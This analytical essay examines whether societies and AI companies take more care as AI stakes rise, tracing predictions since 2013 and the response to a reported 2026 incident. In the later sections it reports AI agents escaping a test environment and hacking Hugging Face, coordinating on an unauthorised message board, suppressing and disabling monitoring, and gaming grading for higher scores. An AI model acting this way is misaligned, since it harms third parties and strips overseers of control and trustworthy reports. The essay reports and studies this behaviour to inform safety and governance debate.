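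If the higher-stakes claim is right and people take more care as the possible harm grows, very large accidents should be rarer than the curve for smaller ones suggests. A commenter under Shlegeris's post guessed that much of the disagreement came from different intuitions about the curve's shape. There have been too few deadly technological accidents to check whether the claim holds for them. For wars, Clauset and colleagues found that civil wars tend to become less intense once they are very large, but that wars between states carry a persistent risk of further escalation. They had year-by-year figures for only 18 interstate wars that lasted more than a year, but the result is consistent with Shah's decision to leave conflicts out and doesn't support the hope that governments hold back as their losses mount.

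### How strong the evidence has to be

Eighty-one years without a catastrophe can therefore change a reasonable person's estimate of the risk only a little, and stories of recklessness have to meet the same standard. In Shah's illustration, the chance of extinction from a particular technology starts at 0.1%. An optimist who has raised that estimate to 10% has already accepted evidence that multiplies the odds by 111, and reaching 50% takes evidence that multiplies the original odds by 999.

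Closing the remaining gap between 10% and 50% means multiplying the odds by nine. On Shlegeris's figures, each independent reckless act multiplies them by six, so two would be enough. But the 10% already allows for a good deal of recklessness, so only conduct worse than the optimist expected should raise it. For Shah, a pandemic from a laboratory would be worse than expected, but one more near miss would not.

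The starting figure is the weaker part of Shah's illustration. He offered two reasons for a figure as low as 0.1%: the scenario involves one particular technology out of many, and "humans tend to try not to go extinct". The second reason is close to the higher-stakes claim itself, so someone who doubts that claim has no reason to accept the starting figure. If they started at 1% and accepted the same evidence as Shah, they would end up at about 53%. Shah made clear that he had not reached his own estimate this way.

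## How AI developers and governments have responded as the stakes rose

Shah and Shlegeris had to argue about hypothetical bets on nuclear weapons. But people recorded predictions about AI years before any system could do much harm, and some of those have now been tested against events.

### What people expected in 2013 and 2019

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make very advanced AI safe. In *Elites and AI* (Muehlhauser, 2013), he asked whether the world's elites, the people who make the most important decisions in governments and companies, would handle the creation of AI well. He answered "probably not" and collected other people's answers. The case for hope was that AI would show visible signs of danger early, that leaders who saw the signs would take precautions, and that the precautions would be enough.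 Muehlhauser thought there was more than a 10% chance that there would be no visible signs. He also thought that leaders often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and that their precautions would probably fall short.

The optimists' arguments relied heavily on incentives. Anna Salamon, a colleague at MIRI, pointed out that Germany would have gained from getting the atomic bomb first, but that if AI "runs away and kills everyone, there's nobody who profits". Shah later made much the same argument about accidents in general. Paul Christiano expected researchers to practise on a slightly easier control problem before facing each harder one. He also thought companies would have about as much commercial reason to fix badly controlled systems as to build more capable ones.

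The economist James Miller thought incentives worked against caution. Two countries that both understood the danger might still race to build AI, since each would want to be first. He compared a company developing such an AI to a gambler considering a bet on a horse that will probably lose, when the world will end if it does. The gambler should bet everything, because either the horse will win or the lost money won't matter. The cryptographer Wei Dai expected a last-minute scramble to slow AI down, which would probably come too late.

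In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy with three visitors, including Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford and now head of an AI company. According to MIRI's published summary, Karnofsky and Amodei thought it relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety and do something useful, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, he says that civilisation doesn't seem to be handling the problem on its own and that he doesn't expect this to change.

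Shah made a more specific prediction in August 2019, when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he said he expected AI systems to fail in ways that don't cause extinction before they could fail in ways that do, and he expected researchers to learn from the early failures. He offered fairness as a counterexample to others' expectation that researchers would patch the visible fault, release the system again and hope for the best. Once people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly, a great deal of research followed. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which Shah considered the right decision because the benefits outweighed the harm.

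Partly for this reason, he gave an extremely rough 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who care most about the distant future. He thought developers would probably be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. Historical case studies, or studies of how AI researchers handle problems, could have changed his mind.

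### Smoke that people can argue about

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) explained why visible signs might not lead to action. He began with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reacted, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Five out of eight groups of three real students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Each student apparently tried to look calm while checking whether the others were worried.

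Yudkowsky predicted that AI would never produce the equivalent of a fire alarm. An alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false. People leave the building anyway, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it and nobody will look foolish for leaving. He expected that people would be able to dispute every sign that human-level AI was close until it arrived.

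His second argument is the "law of continued failure." If a country lets people open bank accounts with only a nine-digit number, and thieves steal a hundred million of these numbers, Yudkowsky would not expect the country to fix the system, because a country competent enough to fix it would never have set it up that way. He applies this to high stakes, arguing that paying people for accuracy can reduce some of their biases but doesn't remove them, and that such payments are clearer and more immediate than "a lot being at stake." This is consistent with the behavior of the Nairobi students, who tried harder for $130 but still got most answers wrong.

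The claim is too strong as a law, since South Korea learned from MERS and the United States learned from the crash at Thule. Yudkowsky also predicted that the heads of major AI research groups would keep publishing articles against worrying about extinction until the very end. That prediction now looks wrong, since several of them publicly give alarming estimates of the risk.

### Whether a warning shot would help

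After Covid, Nate Soares of MIRI argued that the pandemic had already tested whether a disaster would prompt governments to act. In early 2021 he had advised effective altruists to treat biological risk as practice for AI. If they couldn't get governments to ban gain-of-function research, which can make germs more dangerous in order to study them, he thought they had no hope of getting governments to coordinate on AI. By October 2022, Soares (2022) reported in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, they had achieved "approximately nothing". The biological problem had looked far easier to him because governments fund much of the research themselves, few people have an interest in continuing it, and a pandemic had just killed millions. AI has enormous commercial backing, and the argument for expecting disaster is more abstract.

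Readers raised several objections to the argument. One listed cases in which governments had acted vigorously: responding to the attacks of 11 September 2001, preparing for the computer failures expected in 2000, tracking asteroids, and paying to secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War. This reader thought the response depends on factors such as how suddenly the harm arrives, whether it could affect the decision-makers personally, and whether a ready-made solution exists. Another, who had worked on pandemic policy in Britain, came away thinking that policy was easy to influence. A third pointed out that campaigners outside the movement expect major legislation to take six to ten years, so a test that ended after 18 months was too short. In May 2025 the US government did order a pause on federally funded gain-of-function research that it considered dangerous.

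Daniel Kokotajlo thought the best reply was that governments are large and inconsistent. They can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one, so he saw perhaps a 10% chance that they would behave sensibly on AI. This reply undermines both Soares's inference and Yudkowsky's law, which assume that competence carries over from one problem to the next. It also undermines optimistic arguments based on aircraft safety.

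A defender of Soares replied that AI is harder to manage than anything governments have handled so far, so a response as good as the one to the year-2000 problem would not be enough. The defender quoted Yudkowsky, who said nuclear weapons were easier to control because they did not produce streams of gold that grew until, at some unknown point, they set fire to the atmosphere. If AI works like that, each step towards the danger is more profitable than the last, and nobody knows which step will be fatal. The groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments always failed when they were that unsure of the tipping point, even without the incentive of growing profits.

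One commenter suggested that a warning shot might persuade the leading companies to slow down even if governments did nothing. Another had set up a prediction market, which stood at 7%, on whether some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028.

Later writers have focused more on how people prepare. *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that early arguments about AI safety often assumed there would be no warning shots. That assumption now looks weaker, yet almost nobody is planning for one. According to *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, an event influences only people who have already worked out what it would mean, and experts missed several earlier warnings because they couldn't agree about what was happening.

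### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped from one of its test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get past a test of hacking ability. At first, only one or two seemed to be responsible. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that a later investigation found that about 700 agents took part over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

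The Hugging Face breach was close to the kind of early failure Shah predicted in 2019. It did real harm to another company, killed nobody and became public. He also expected developers to learn from such failures, a prediction that held up poorly before the breach and better after it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI's own technical review, that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments.

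OpenAI responded quickly to the break-in. It paused some work with its most advanced models, isolated its test systems more strictly and slowed its testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes a report that the company stopped training its next model, Astra, for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was "a good time to slow down".

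OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe spending a total of six days at the company. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They state that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where their report says otherwise. Six days is a short time to examine 1,200 agents, and OpenAI chose whether to admit the investigators. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants such investigations to become routine because it has recorded dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

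People disagreed about what the break-in meant, much as Yudkowsky had predicted. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told Fortune it was clear evidence that society doesn't know how to build more powerful agents in a fully safe way (*OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026). Hannes Cools, a social scientist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that talk of an AI acting on its own took some of the blame off the company, even though people had decided to switch off the AI's safeguards. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* points out that OpenAI had also instructed the model to attempt advanced attacks.

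An earlier forum discussion, *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, described a persuasive case as one where a model is caught undermining security in a way that only misalignment and an attempt to escape could explain. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't quite meet that standard, because someone can still call it an overzealous attempt to pass a test. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, still called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

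The disagreement hindered action less than Yudkowsky's argument suggests it should have. Within a week, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). This looks very much like the event that the prediction market had given a 7% chance, and it supports Karnofsky and Amodei's view of how easily people rally. Whether they have also been right about useful action depends on what happens after the letter.

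Governments moved more slowly. Two members of Congress soon introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle or shut them down. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and calls its conduct a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from risky practices. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI answered that he had singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, which, if true, makes the problem more worrying. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to investigate both OpenAI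 and Anthropic, possibly that month.

### Promises and laws

Companies had written safety policies long before the break-in, and they have kept revising them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Its first version repeatedly used the word "commit". Later versions weakened the wording, and the third mostly dropped the word. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its own policy, the Preparedness Framework. It had concluded that Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

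A pessimist would say that companies are loosening their promises just as keeping them starts to require sacrifices. Shah told Wiblin in December 2025 that firm promises were a mistake because the best precautions keep changing. For example, a few years earlier many researchers wanted to train models on more writing about AI safety so that the models could help with the research. Many now want to remove that writing from the training data, partly because it describes the safeguards that a misaligned system would have to evade. Shah also thinks a public promise can't bind a company that wants to get out of it. He may well be right, but this means that outsiders can't rely on a company's restraint when it requires a real sacrifice, which is when they would most need it.

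Shah recommends thinking of AI companies as apathetic instead of hostile. They care about safety, but an AI model has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that improves one can damage others, so a company can make only a few safety improvements at a time. In the effort model, each unit of effort achieves less than it would in a simpler organisation. Shah's team at Google DeepMind can advise against releasing a model but can't forbid it. He would like outside experts to have enough access to judge what companies actually do.

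Some of this oversight is on its way into law.

| Law | Date | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2026 | The Commission can inspect models, restrict sales and fine companies |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
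| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Yearly independent audits, starting in 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | December 2027 and August 2028 | Safety duties for uses such as hiring and medical devices |

The last of these has been postponed. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that an amendment delayed the duties, which were originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. The delay mostly concerns everyday uses of AI, so it is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks. The Commission's powers over the most capable models, which are more relevant to catastrophe, began on time.

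New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any developer that has to publish a framework, while the European Union can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) cites lawyers who think an exemption for research puts internal testing outside the Act. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test. Shah thinks a misaligned model could cause trouble more easily inside the company that made it, where it has more access, than after release. A law that applies only once a product is on sale could therefore miss the most dangerous period.

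### Agreeing on a limit

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI leaders increasingly agree they may soon need to slow down, though any company that did so alone would be at a disadvantage. Miller had predicted this dilemma, but not that the companies would complain about it publicly and ask a government to help them out of it.

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Companies could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Their suggested measure is perplexity, which is roughly the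 number of equally likely options a model leaves open for the next piece of text. A model that predicts text better has a lower perplexity.

Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's figures on this measure and offered to work with OpenAI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He said that using it would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour and can make a model more capable without making it much better at predicting text.

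Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before it becomes uncontrollable, and the experiments on tipping points suggest why an agreed limit could help. With a definite limit, even a somewhat arbitrary one, each company would know what the others had promised. But crossing the limit would not by itself cause the disaster, so the threat of disaster would not enforce the agreement as it does in Barrett's model. Someone would have to check for violations and punish them, and both are harder if companies can game the measure used to set the limit.

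An agreement among American companies would also leave out China. In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks mentions this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). The incident channel may be the most useful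 part so far, because the two governments can use it without first agreeing on what counts as dangerous.

### Effort, danger and the remaining risk

People are making more effort than in 2013. Shah began working on AI safety in 2017, and Wiblin places him among the first few per cent of people to do so professionally, so the field must have grown many times over. Google DeepMind used to ask its researchers what had changed their minds about safety. With one exception, they named an improvement in AI's abilities, such as the release of GPT-4. These researchers became more concerned as the danger became easier to see, which supports the higher-stakes claim on the point where the surveys of the public were most discouraging.

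The response to AI is an imperfect test of whether humanity handles higher-stakes problems better. In 2013, the worst that AI could eventually do was already human extinction. Since then, systems have become able to do more damage, disaster has come to seem nearer, and AI has become far more profitable and famous. Any of these changes could explain the extra effort, and the profits have also strengthened the reasons to hurry.

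Safety efforts don't seem to have grown as fast as the danger. OpenAI missed several chances to act before July. In its first statement about the break-in, it said it expected such incidents to become more common. Its troubles continued after it tightened its controls. Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, and it later published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Illinois will begin its audits in 2028, but according to the employees' letter, leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

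Shah worries more about government than about safety research. He thinks AI should speed up safety research along with other AI research, because the two are so similar. Governing AI takes different skills, which AI systems may lack, and he doubts that officials will want to use AI for it. When Wiblin objected that some organisations already plan to, Shah replied that they were a small fraction of the people involved. He had no particular problem in mind that only governments could solve, but thought it would be shocking if none arose.

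It is harder to judge whether the risk itself has fallen, because nobody can observe what would have happened with less effort. If Christiano's 2023 estimates were right, the risk could be much lower than it would have been without any effort and still be higher than it was ten years ago. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He gave no number, so it is unclear how far this departs from his 2023 estimate.

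His reason bears on his 2013 expectation that commercial incentives would keep AI systems reasonably well controlled. He now worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were trying to get better scores. Companies have a strong incentive to fix a system that visibly misbehaves, but much less incentive to fix one that scores well.
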